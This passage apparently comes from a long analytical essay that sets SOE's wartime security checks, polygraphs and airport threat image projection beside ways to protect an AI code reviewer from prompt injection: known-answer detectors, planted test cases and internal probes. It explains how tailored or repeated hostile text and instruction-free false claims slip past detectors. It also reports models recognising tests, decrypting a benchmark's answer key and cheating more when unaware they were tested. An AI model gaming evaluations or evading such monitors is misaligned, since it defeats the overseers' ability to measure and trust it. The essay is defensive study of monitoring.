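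Interrogators learned that such checks existed and demanded them, so SOE gave some operators two. A captured operator could reveal the first, often called the bluff check, but had to keep the second, the true check, secret. His captors would then send messages that looked correct to them, but London could see that the true check was missing. Lauwers apparently made up his own bluff. He told the Germans that his check was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop".

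A suspicious captor who had recorded the operator's earlier messages could test such a story by decoding them and looking for a regular mistake. He could also send a message with the check he had been given and watch how London responded, so the secret depended on London's discretion as well as the prisoner's.

### The Englandspiel

German police arrested Lauwers in The Hague on 6 March 1942, with three coded messages in his pocket. Herman Giskes, who ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, persuaded him to resume transmitting. Lauwers first sent the three old messages, which already contained his real check. On 19 March he sent the first message written by Giskes and left the check out.

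The warning reached London, where MI6, which still received SOE's radio traffic, noticed the missing check and told SOE. Lauwers had included the check in all 17 messages he sent while free. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, nevertheless blamed its absence on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed an agent's arrival but went ahead with a supply drop. Lauwers took the postponement as a sign that London had understood and was deceiving the Germans in turn, which encouraged him to keep transmitting.

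On the night of 27 March a German reception party captured the agent Nol Baatsen when he landed by parachute. More agents followed, and many brought radios and codes that the Germans could use in the same way. By late October Giskes was running 12 radio channels to London. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or "England game".

Other prisoners also left out their checks. Han Jordaan, whom the Germans caught in May 1942, gave up his code but not his check, and a German operator sent a message in his name without it. Staff in London replied by asking him to teach a new operator how to use a security check and reminding him to use his own. Jordaan then had little choice but to tell Giskes what it was. When Gerard van Hemert's messages arrived without a check that summer, the London staff noted its absence on the telegrams but stayed in contact.

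SOE judged messages mainly by their content, which Giskes wrote. Lauwers's colleague Thijs Taconis had been in German custody since March 1942, but in August Giskes reported that Taconis had led a failed attack on a German radio station at Kootwijk. The Germans had staged the attack with blank ammunition, and the Dutch newspapers reported it. Blizard told the group that Taconis had won a British decoration.

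The operation's last agents parachuted in during May 1943. Two prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped that August and got word to London through Switzerland, but Giskes had already used a captured radio to warn the British that both men now worked for Germany. The British arrested them when they reached Britain. On 1 April 1944 Giskes ended the deception by sending a mocking, uncoded farewell on every channel.

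By then the Germans had collected 95 drops, with about 33,000 pounds of explosives and 75 transmitters. The Royal Air Force had lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on flights to the Netherlands, a loss rate above 10 per cent when 1 to 3 per cent was normal. The prison camp at Haaren held 56 captured agents in August 1943, 48 from SOE and 8 from MI6, and most of them did not survive the war. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong put the death toll, including members of the resistance, at 130.

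### Leo Marks and the "HH" test

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, handled the messages that nobody could decode. Agents in every country sent garbled messages because they made mistakes when coding in haste and fear. In December 1942 he noticed that the Dutch section's agents almost never did. englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, which draws on his memoir, mentions only one Dutch operator whose messages the decoders regularly failed to read. Marks suspected that the other Dutch messages came from people working at their ease, such as German cryptographers.

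Marks raised this with Seymour Bingham, Blizard's successor, who assured him that all was well. Marks then urged his superiors not to discuss the matter with the Dutch section, because it might ask its agents why they were leaving out their checks. In March 1943, two senior officers questioned him about his report. Agents continued to parachute into German hands until May.

Marks also arranged a test, though it would have been more useful a year earlier. German military operators habitually ended their transmissions with the letters HH, for "Heil Hitler". On 19 July 1943 an SOE station ended a message to the Netherlands with HH, and the operator at the other end immediately sent HH back. An operator trained in England would more likely have been puzzled. The test was good because the Germans did not know about it, and the operator replied from habit before anyone could think.

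Historians can't check Marks's 1998 memoir against SOE's telegrams, because MI6 burned them after the war. Nor can they check Lauwers's recollection that he had worked the word "caught" into his transmissions. There is better evidence that security checks were missing. Richard Dobson, the Dutch section's last wartime head, said in August 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

### Why London carried on

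SOE had some good reasons for ignoring the checks. Many agents had weak transmitters, and their messages arrived incomplete or garbled. If a check consisted of one wrong letter, static could hide it or produce a false one. SOE also knew that a prisoner might give his check away, so it put little faith in any check. According to TracesOfWar, staff looked into each missing check separately and kept no long-term record.

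That last habit may have mattered most. Seventeen correct messages in a row show that Lauwers was careful, but they don't rule out an operator who forgets his check as often as one time in six. A single omission was therefore weak evidence. But if such an operator's lapses were independent, he would omit the check three times in a row in fewer than one case in 200. A broken radio or failing nerves could make the lapses cluster, but London had enough messages to see a lasting change that began in March 1942.

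MI6 handled the same kind of warning differently. It reportedly broke off contact with Willem van der Reyden, an operator the Germans had captured in February 1942, after he sent a message without his check. It did so again in October, when the Germans tried to use Peter Niermeyer's radio. This suggests that the checks could work when someone acted on them, though this account of MI6's vigilance rests largely on one secondary source. SOE's mistakes still endangered MI6's agents. The Germans had found Niermeyer through an SOE agent who landed with money and an identity card for him.

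There is little evidence for the theory, argued by some Dutch writers, that the British knew what was happening and sacrificed the agents, perhaps to mislead the Germans about the coming invasion, though englandspiel.eu leaves the possibility open. The Allies had not chosen an invasion site when the operation began, SOE had no authority to run such a deception, and it is hard to see what Britain gained from a second year of losses. Pieter Hans Hoets, who had promoted the theory, later withdrew it for lack of evidence. Others suspected Bingham of treason, but the Englandspiel was under way before he took charge.

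Incompetence remains the most likely explanation, along with an organisation's usual reluctance to believe bad news about its own work. The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call it "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity. He adds that other SOE sections also missed signs of captured radios. This counts against both conspiracy theories, because neither a Dutch traitor nor a secret Dutch plan would explain the same failure in Belgium and France.

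### The reply that exposed a second check

In France the Germans ran a similar radio deception, and London gave away a secret there too. Writers disagree about which operator was involved, but they usually name Gilbert Norman of Prosper, SOE's largest network around Paris. The Germans captured him in June 1943, and a few days later they sent a message in his name without his true check. London replied that he had forgotten it and told him to be more careful. The Germans now knew that a second check existed, and they soon got it from him.

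London's reply did more harm than silence would have. Until then, every message the Germans sent had carried a warning that someone in London might eventually have acted on, but afterwards they included the correct check, which made their messages look genuine.

SOE did sometimes detect that a radio was under enemy control. Lionel Lee, captured on landing in France in early 1944, misled the Germans about how he laid out his messages. London eventually recognised that the messages sent from his radio were false, but too late to save Lee, whom the Germans executed.

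### The known-answer check

Researchers have given language models a test that resembles a security check. The idea goes back to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima, and Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, describe how it works:

1. Draw a random string *k*, for example seven letters.
2. Write an instruction that tells a model to repeat *k* once and ignore the text that follows.
3. Attach the suspect text *x* and run the model.
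4. Flag *x* if *k* does not appear in the output.

The rule flags an input *x* if the model's output doesn't contain the string *k* that it was instructed to repeat. In symbols, this is *k* ∉ *g*(*d(k)* ‖ *x*), where *g* is the model, *d(k)* is the instruction and ‖ joins two texts. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads a sentence from a film review and correctly repeats the string. When the same sentence comes with a request to judge the mood of another review, the model answers "negative" and leaves out the string.

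The software company could run this check on each submission before its reviewer sees it. The detector would normally be a second, smaller model, so the check tests the submission and not the reviewer. The check adds little time. In the paper's experiments, one query to the detector took about 1.6 seconds, while the main model's own task took 15.3 seconds.

An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector. It sometimes ignores hostile text and repeats the string, and sometimes loses the string for no sinister reason. DataSentinel improves on it by making the detector deliberately gullible, so that almost any instruction in the text will distract it. Training alternates between two steps. A simulated attacker first adjusts hostile text so that the detector still repeats the string while the main model does what the attacker wants. The detector's weights then change to reduce this quantity:

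β × (average error on clean texts) − (average error on hostile texts)

"Error" measures how far the detector is from repeating the string, and β sets the weight given to clean texts. The detector therefore learns to repeat the string after clean text and to fail to repeat it after hostile text, including text designed to evade detection. Three rounds were enough, and training took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

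The team tested DataSentinel on seven short language tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar, using 700 clean texts and 35,700 hostile ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of clean texts it flagged, was close to 0% on every task, and its miss rate, the share of hostile texts it let through, was at most 7%. The plain check had false alarm rates of up to 10% and miss rates of up to 21%. When the researchers tailored hostile texts to each detector, the plain check missed up to half of them on some tasks, while DataSentinel missed at most 6% on six of the seven.

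How well the plain check works depends on how gullible the model is. When the researchers tried it on a model trained with StruQ to follow only its instruction channel, the check missed 99 per cent of the tailored texts, because the model ignored the instructions in them and repeated the string. Of the missed texts, 5 per cent still made the same model carry out the hostile task during its real work. A text can pass the check and still lead to a wrong verdict because the model has a different instruction during the check.

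### Long documents

Code changes, papers and job applications are much longer than the texts in that experiment. Four of DataSentinel's five developers have since tested it on these kinds of documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic documents of each type, many of them thousands of words long, and measured how often each detector made mistakes on documents with and without hostile text.

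| Material | Plain check: false alarms | Plain check: misses | DataSentinel: false alarms | DataSentinel: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Emails | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Résumés | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Papers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The plain check flagged every clean document as well as every hostile one, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart. DataSentinel flagged every clean paper, nearly every clean résumé, and more than half of the clean code submissions. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports that existing detectors, including this family, get much worse as texts get longer.

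The 2026 experiments do not establish why. A small model may stop following a short instruction after thousands of words of other material. In that case the company, like SOE with static, can't tell an innocent loss of the string from a hostile one. Code may add another difficulty, because programmers fill it with comments telling one another what to do. DataSentinel's developers acknowledge that it can mistake harmless instructions for hostile ones.

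The company could cut each submission into short pieces and check them separately, but this would cause more false alarms. With 50 pieces and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent for each, about 40 per cent of honest submissions would contain at least one flagged piece, if the errors were independent. A larger detector would probably remember the string better, but it might also resist hostile instructions better and so miss more of them.

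Newer detectors of other designs may work better for the company. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors on material that AI agents receive from outside sources. The best two caught more than 70 per cent of the hostile text with false alarms near zero. But all the hostile text came from fixed templates, and the paper presents its detection rates as upper bounds.

### How far the parallel holds

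A wartime security check depended on the prisoner still being loyal. Van der Reyden knew the Germans had him and deliberately left out the mark. A model that obeys a hostile comment does not know it has been compromised and does not choose to signal it. If the company told its reviewer to add a secret word to every honest verdict, a compromised reviewer would probably add the word to its false approvals too. The known-answer check does not depend on the model's cooperation. It works when the hostile text is disruptive enough to keep the model from doing an unrelated task.

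The known-answer check is safer than SOE's in one respect. Jordaan's check was the same in every message, so once Giskes had it he could use it indefinitely. The company can draw a new string each time, so a contributor can't learn it in advance. But the contributor doesn't need the string if he can write a comment that sways the reviewer without stopping the detector from repeating it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) calls known-answer checks "particularly fragile" against attackers who know how the detector works.

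DataSentinel had near-perfect results in its own 2025 tests but did less well in later ones. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 13 sets of tasks, many of them unlike those in its original evaluation. Hostile text that simply stated its demand succeeded 26 per cent of the time with the detector in place and 56 per cent without it. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the detector and 99 per cent without it.

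An attacker who can revise his text benefits from any explanation of why it failed. If the company's system automatically told a contributor that his comments had triggered the injection detector, it would repeat London's mistake with Norman. It would do better to send flagged submissions quietly to a person and give the contributor the same acknowledgement as everyone else. Honest contributors would then wait without knowing why, which is a real drawback if the detector often flags them.

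Frequent false alarms also make it harder to act on a real one. Van Hemert's telegrams carried a note about the missing check, but London went on sending agents. If a company's detector flags half of all honest code, its staff will soon approve flagged changes out of habit. The company could instead block every flagged change automatically, but only if the detector is accurate enough on the kind of submissions it receives. The accuracy needed depends partly on how rare real attacks are.

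The hardest case for a monitor is an attack that sets the same kind of task as the operator did. In the 2025 experiments, DataSentinel was supposed to protect a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative. When the attacker also wanted such a judgement and could tailor the text to the detector, DataSentinel's miss rate rose to 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the plain check. Liu and colleagues concede this weakness and explain that the attacker then needs no instruction. He can supply material that leads the model to the wrong answer, and the detector finds no command in it. Geng and colleagues found something similar when false information was planted in the sources for a question-answering system. These attacks still succeeded 44 per cent of the time with DataSentinel in place.

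Attackers usually want a monitor to give one of its ordinary verdicts. The detector has something to catch when a contributor writes a comment ordering the reviewer to approve his change. But a false claim that the security team has already checked the code contains no order, so the detector will probably repeat its string and miss the attack. It would also have had little to detect in most of the hidden text that Zhang's group found in résumés.

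The company can still use the check on short texts, such as individual comments, if it first measures the false alarm rate on its own honest submissions. A missing string is then a reason for a person to read the comment, but the company still needs another way to check the reviewer's verdict when the string is present.

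## Planted cases and questions with known answers

The most direct way for a case officer to check a source is to ask him a question the intelligence service can already answer, or set him a task whose result the service can observe for itself, and compare his report with the truth. Intelligence services call this operational testing. Orleans lists it among six traditional methods of asset validation, along with the polygraph and surveillance.

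The CIA learned little from its test questions to GTPROLOGUE, who put off answering the hard ones until after his promised escape. A source who recognises a test can stall or get help with the answer, so a good test looks like ordinary work. Leo Marks's "HH" test worked because it looked routine.

### What the KGB could learn from Ames

The KGB had a chance to test Aldrich Ames in this way. Throughout 1990 Ames warned his handlers in the KGB's foreign branch about GTPROLOGUE. The branch could compare his reports with the domestic branch's own record of the operation. If he had left the case out, or got wrong what someone in his post should have known, his handlers would have had reason to doubt his access or his honesty.

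Orleans infers that the KGB treated Ames's reports as a test, but the article cites no record of anyone making the comparison. The test would have been a good one, because Ames apparently believed that GTPROLOGUE was a danger to him. His handler assured him that GTPROLOGUE would not expose him, which might have made a suspicious officer wonder how the handler knew.

### Marked information

A service can also plant a piece of information and see where it turns up. If only one suspect received it and it appears elsewhere, he is the likely source.

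In a well-documented case from outside intelligence work, Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected in 2019 that someone was passing her private Instagram posts to The Sun. She posted invented stories that only one account could see, and they appeared in the newspaper. The account belonged to Rebekah Vardy, who sued for libel and lost in London's High Court in 2022. The judge found it likely that Vardy's agent had passed the stories on, with Vardy's knowledge. Rooney had used the invented stories to trace the leak to an account, but establishing who was responsible took other evidence.

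Begoum describes a more elaborate version, in which a service feeds the enemy material designed to provoke a response, then watches for that response through a separate operation. In 1986 the CIA's Soviet division ran operations to find out whether the KGB had penetrated its communications with stations abroad. Orleans reports that the division found no penetration, which cleared the communications but did not expose Ames.

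An attacker who obtained the AI code reviewer's instructions could use them to tailor his text. To detect a leak, the software company could put marked information in the instructions, such as the name of a non-existent internal tool. If a contributor's comment later named that tool, the instructions would probably have leaked. This would not show whether the reviewer's verdicts were right, so the company needs planted cases to check them.

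### False bombs at airport checkpoints

Airports have been planting cases for a long time. Their X-ray screeners almost never see a real bomb, so a supervisor can't judge them by their record on real ones. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

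Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The system added threat images to 2.9 per cent of bag scans. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item.

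But the planted images were easier to detect. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, while their average score on planted images rose to around 90 per cent over the four years. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, and some may have come from seeing the same images again, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate the realism of a sample of planted images, and Buser and colleagues summarise the result as about a third looking unrealistic. A score on planted cases is therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

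Planted cases can also make people search better. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether planting more of them would help (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In one experiment, students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters. They found 75.6 per cent of the real targets when extra ones were planted, compared with 68.0 per cent without. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and the students got no better at finding the other.

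Planted cases will measure the performance of a code reviewer that starts afresh with each submission, but they won't improve it, because the reviewer can't notice that flaws have become more common. The students' narrow improvement is still a warning to the company that even people, who can learn from practice, may get no better at catching a kind of threat that nobody has planted.

### Building planted cases for a monitor

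The company should start with real changes that its staff have examined closely, and make several versions of each. Comparing the versions can show whether the reviewer was turned against the company or failed to spot a flaw.

| Planted change | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code, ordinary comments | Approve | The reviewer raises false alarms |
| Sound code, with an innocent comment that reads like an instruction | Approve | It mistakes normal remarks for attacks |
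| Flawed code, ordinary comments | Reject | It can't find this kind of flaw |
| The same flawed code, with a hostile comment | Reject | The comment turned or deceived it, if it reliably rejected the version without the comment |

Including sound versions among the planted cases matters because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every attack. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms at the airport they studied, because the system planted only threats and screeners also had legitimate reasons to stop ordinary bags, such as oversized bottles of liquid. They note that systems using complete stored images of bags can also show harmless bags.

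Planted changes should arrive through the normal queue, from accounts with believable histories, and be about as long and as untidy as real work. A separate system must keep every planted flaw out of the product, whatever the reviewer decides. The company could also run the whole set through a copy of the reviewer in an afternoon, but that would test only the model and its instructions. Planting cases in live work also tests the surrounding software, which might cut off long files or switch to a new version of the model without anyone noticing.

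The reviewer must not be able to reach the answer key. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A code reviewer that can search the company's files might similarly find a list of planted changes. Account names or numbering that the company uses only for tests could also reveal which changes are planted.

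The company also needs to renew the set of planted cases because test material can leak, even though a reviewer without memory won't grow familiar with the cases as a screener might. Anthropic notes that benchmark answers reach the public web through papers, blog posts and code sites. A later model might train on leaked material, and a contributor who saw the planted attacks would know which ones to avoid.

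### What 300 correct verdicts prove

Suppose the company plants 300 flawed changes with hostile comments and the reviewer rejects them all. Its true miss rate, here the share of such changes it would approve, need not be zero. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct verdicts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to exactly 5 per cent:

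*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Hostile cases, no misses | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The rule applies only when there are no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Only hostile cases count towards *n*, because the reviewer can't miss an attack in a sound change. If the company receives 1,000 changes a week, plants another 30 and makes half of those hostile, it will need 20 weeks to collect 300 hostile cases, and it will have to start again with each new version of the model.

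Repeating the same attack can make the results less independent. If the company writes ten hostile comments and puts each into 30 different changes, the reviewer may treat all 30 copies of a comment alike. In the worst case the company has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. Varied attacks are therefore more useful than many copies of a few.

Even 300 distinct cases support a claim only about attacks drawn from the same source. The screeners' scores had a similar limit, since real items in covert tests were harder to find than planted ones. An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for text that the reviewer handles badly. A reviewer with a low average miss rate may still fail every time on one kind of comment.

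Repeated attempts also help an attacker. If each new text had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 texts would give him a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The company should therefore limit repeated submissions and have skilled people attack a copy of the reviewer, revising their texts as they go. The number of attempts they need is a rough measure of how hard the reviewer is to turn, but a more skilful or luckier attacker may need fewer.

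### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that the reviewer treats planted changes like real ones. Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test session as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

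Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

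*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. The models had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one moved results substantially in opposite directions.

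*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, behaved better when told about the test. In a setting that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line saying that the setting belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also be more consistent with the OpenAI results than it first appears, because the added line revealed something about what the test measured.

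Anthropic's own figures suggest that recognising tests is affecting more of its models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit records, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

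Most of this research concerns models that carry out long tasks, and a reviewer reading one code change at a time probably has fewer clues that it is being tested. The company can check this by giving copies of the reviewer a mixture of its own planted and real changes and asking which are which, as Li and colleagues did. They found that no single set of questions worked well for every model, so the company should try several wordings. If the copies do no better than chance, the reviewer is unlikely to be treating planted cases differently. If they do much better, the company should find out what gives the planted changes away and rebuild them. Until then, it should distrust the 1 per cent bound, because a reviewer might examine a recognised test more carefully than ordinary work.

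### When another AI marks the answers

If a reviewer only approves or rejects, a simple program can score it by comparing its verdicts with the answer key. Written reports are harder to score because someone has to decide whether the reviewer found the planted flaw. Companies with thousands of reports to score will be tempted to use another model, called an AI judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how such judges perform on material produced under attack. People labelled 6,642 responses from four language models as harmful or harmless, and the researchers compared those labels with the verdicts of four specialised AI judges. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better on average. Their accuracy varied with the attack method, the model that wrote the response and the subject. One judge was right about 45 per cent of the time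 on one model's responses to plain harmful requests, and up to 58 per cent of the time on another's.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so a company that took a majority vote would have been confident in the wrong answer.

These figures probably make AI judges look worse than they are in everyday use. The researchers gave people only responses that a fifth AI judge had flagged as harmful, which left out many easy cases, such as plain refusals. The four judges are also older, specialised models, and a strong current model might do better. But the company will plant difficult cases, so a good record on ordinary reports won't show that an AI judge can score them.

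An unreliable judge also weakens the statistical bound. If it detects only half of the reviewer's misses, 300 hostile cases with no recorded miss support an upper bound of about 2 per cent instead of 1. The company can estimate how many misses the judge overlooks by having staff read a sample of the reports it passed. The company should repeat this check whenever it changes the reviewer, the judge or the kinds of attack it plants. The judge should see the reviewer's report and the answer key, but not the hostile comment, which might subvert the judge as well.

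## Polygraphs and readings of a model's internal state

Planted cases show how often an AI code reviewer fails on similar attacks, but not whether a comment in a particular submission subverted it, because nobody knows the correct verdict for that submission. A company with access to the model could measure its internal state while it reads. Intelligence services have long tried something similar on people with the polygraph.

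### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records several bodily processes, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers whether the person is lying from how the readings change between questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, explains the basic weakness of this inference, which is that an honest person's anxiety about the test can change the readings, as a liar's fear of exposure does. Truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may respond much as liars do.

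The wording of the question also matters. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a definite answer, but security screening relies on broader questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may wonder whether some old conversation counts.

The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, nearly all of poor quality and most about mock crimes. In those studies, polygraphs separated lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The council expected them to do worse in screening, for which it had a single, flawed field study.

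### Two spies who passed

Aldrich Ames took his first CIA polygraph in March 1962, when he joined as a clerk and was not yet a spy. He passed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024) reports that he passed again in 1986 and 1991, while he was selling secrets to Moscow. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him $1.8 million. He bought a $540,000 house with cash while earning less than $70,000 a year.

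Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says* relays a Washington Post account of a draft report in which the CIA's inspector general criticised the polygraph office for passing Ames both times despite indications that he had lied about money. If that is right, the tests failed partly because the examiners discounted a warning. Evidence from outside the tests eventually exposed him.

Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba until her arrest in September 2001. Cuba had recruited her in 1984, the year before she joined the agency. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) has a section headed "Montes Encounters and Beats the Polygraph", in a part that covers her career up to 1994. Censors removed most of that section, so the public version doesn't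 explain how she beat the test. The DIA kept polygraph charts for only 90 days, so investigators could not review hers. The inspector general recommended keeping them for at least 35 years.

These cases prove that a spy can pass a polygraph, but we can't use them to estimate how often spies do. They became famous because the test failed, and no comparable list exists of the spies it stopped.

### The case for using it anyway

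After documenting a spy who beat the polygraph, the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended using polygraphs more. The Defense Intelligence Agency tested some employees but not applicants. The inspector general wanted the agency to test everyone applying for a post with top-secret access, as the CIA and the National Security Agency did.

One reason was deterrence. The review concludes that four American spies (Pollard, Souther, Hall and Pelton) would not have applied for jobs that required a counterintelligence polygraph, because they feared it would expose them. Claims about what a spy would have done are hard to check. Montes knew in 1985 that the DIA did not test applicants, but she later said she had applied because the job offered useful information. Even if the test deters spies, some may apply to an agency that doesn't use it.

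The other reason was that people often admit things when they expect a machine to catch them. The review cites the Joint Security Commission, which reported in February 1994, a week after Ames's arrest. CIA and NSA officials told the commission that applicants' admissions saved them the cost of many background investigations. A medical office said that the tests helped it screen out 50 to 75 per cent of the most troubled applicants. These results benefit an employer, but few troubled applicants are spies, and someone trained as a spy has good reason to admit nothing important.

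The National Research Council thought both benefits likely, but pointed out that they come from people's belief in the polygraph rather than from its accuracy. That belief can do harm if it leads an agency to relax its other precautions.

Polygraphs can deter misconduct and prompt confessions, but fear of a test won't stop an AI code reviewer from obeying a hostile comment, and the reviewer has no hidden wrongdoing to confess. Contributors might behave better if they thought the company could detect attacks, but a contributor using a throwaway account has little to fear. The company therefore has to judge any measurement of the model almost entirely on its accuracy.

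### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph examiner must decide how suspicious a chart has to look before the person fails. A low threshold catches more guilty people but also accuses more innocent ones. Researchers compare tests without choosing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of guilty people the test catches against the share of innocent people it accuses, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty person gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

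The National Research Council called the same measure an accuracy index and found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data. For a worked example, it assumed an index of 0.90, which was higher than it expected from real screening, and 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. At a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. Only 8 of the 1,606 people who failed, or about 0.5 per cent, would be spies.

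The result is so poor because spies are rare. The base rate, meaning the share of real cases before anyone runs a test, is only 0.1 per cent. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies the test catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged person is a spy is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *s* is 0.80 and *f* is 0.16, so the probability that someone who fails is a spy is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005. Failing the test raises the probability that someone is a spy fivefold, but the odds are still about 200 to 1 that he is loyal. The council's stricter threshold fails only 39 loyal employees, which raises the probability to 2 in 41, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

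The same calculation works for a monitor. Suppose it reads 100,000 documents, 100 of which turn it, and the company screens them all with the plain known-answer check. At the worst rates from its tests on short texts, a miss rate of 21 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the check flags 79 of the documents that turn the monitor and 9,990 of those that don't.

| Test | Real cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
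|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, low threshold | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict threshold | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |
| Known-answer check | 79 of 100 | 9,990 of 99,900 | 0.8% |

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the check missed nothing, only 100 of 10,090 flags would be right, or just under 1 per cent. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent. Alternatively, the company could run the check only on material it already suspects. If one in ten of those documents turned the monitor, 47 per cent of the check's flags would be right.

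The council advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for patients who test positive, while there is no better test for people who fail a polygraph. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from more polygraph screening to none.

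The software company can follow up by rerunning the reviewer on the 10,069 flagged submissions with their comments removed. This takes some computing time, whereas investigating 1,606 employees takes years and damages careers.

### Reading a model's internal state

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, which later layers use to compute the response. An internal signal is a measurement of this computation rather than of the model's written output.

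The simplest way to get one is with a linear probe. Researchers record activations while the model reads some texts with hostile instructions and some without. They then look for a set of weights **w** and a constant *b* that separate the two groups:

*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the activation, and a higher *z* means the text is more likely to be hostile. The probe leaves the model unchanged and can score the text before the model writes anything.

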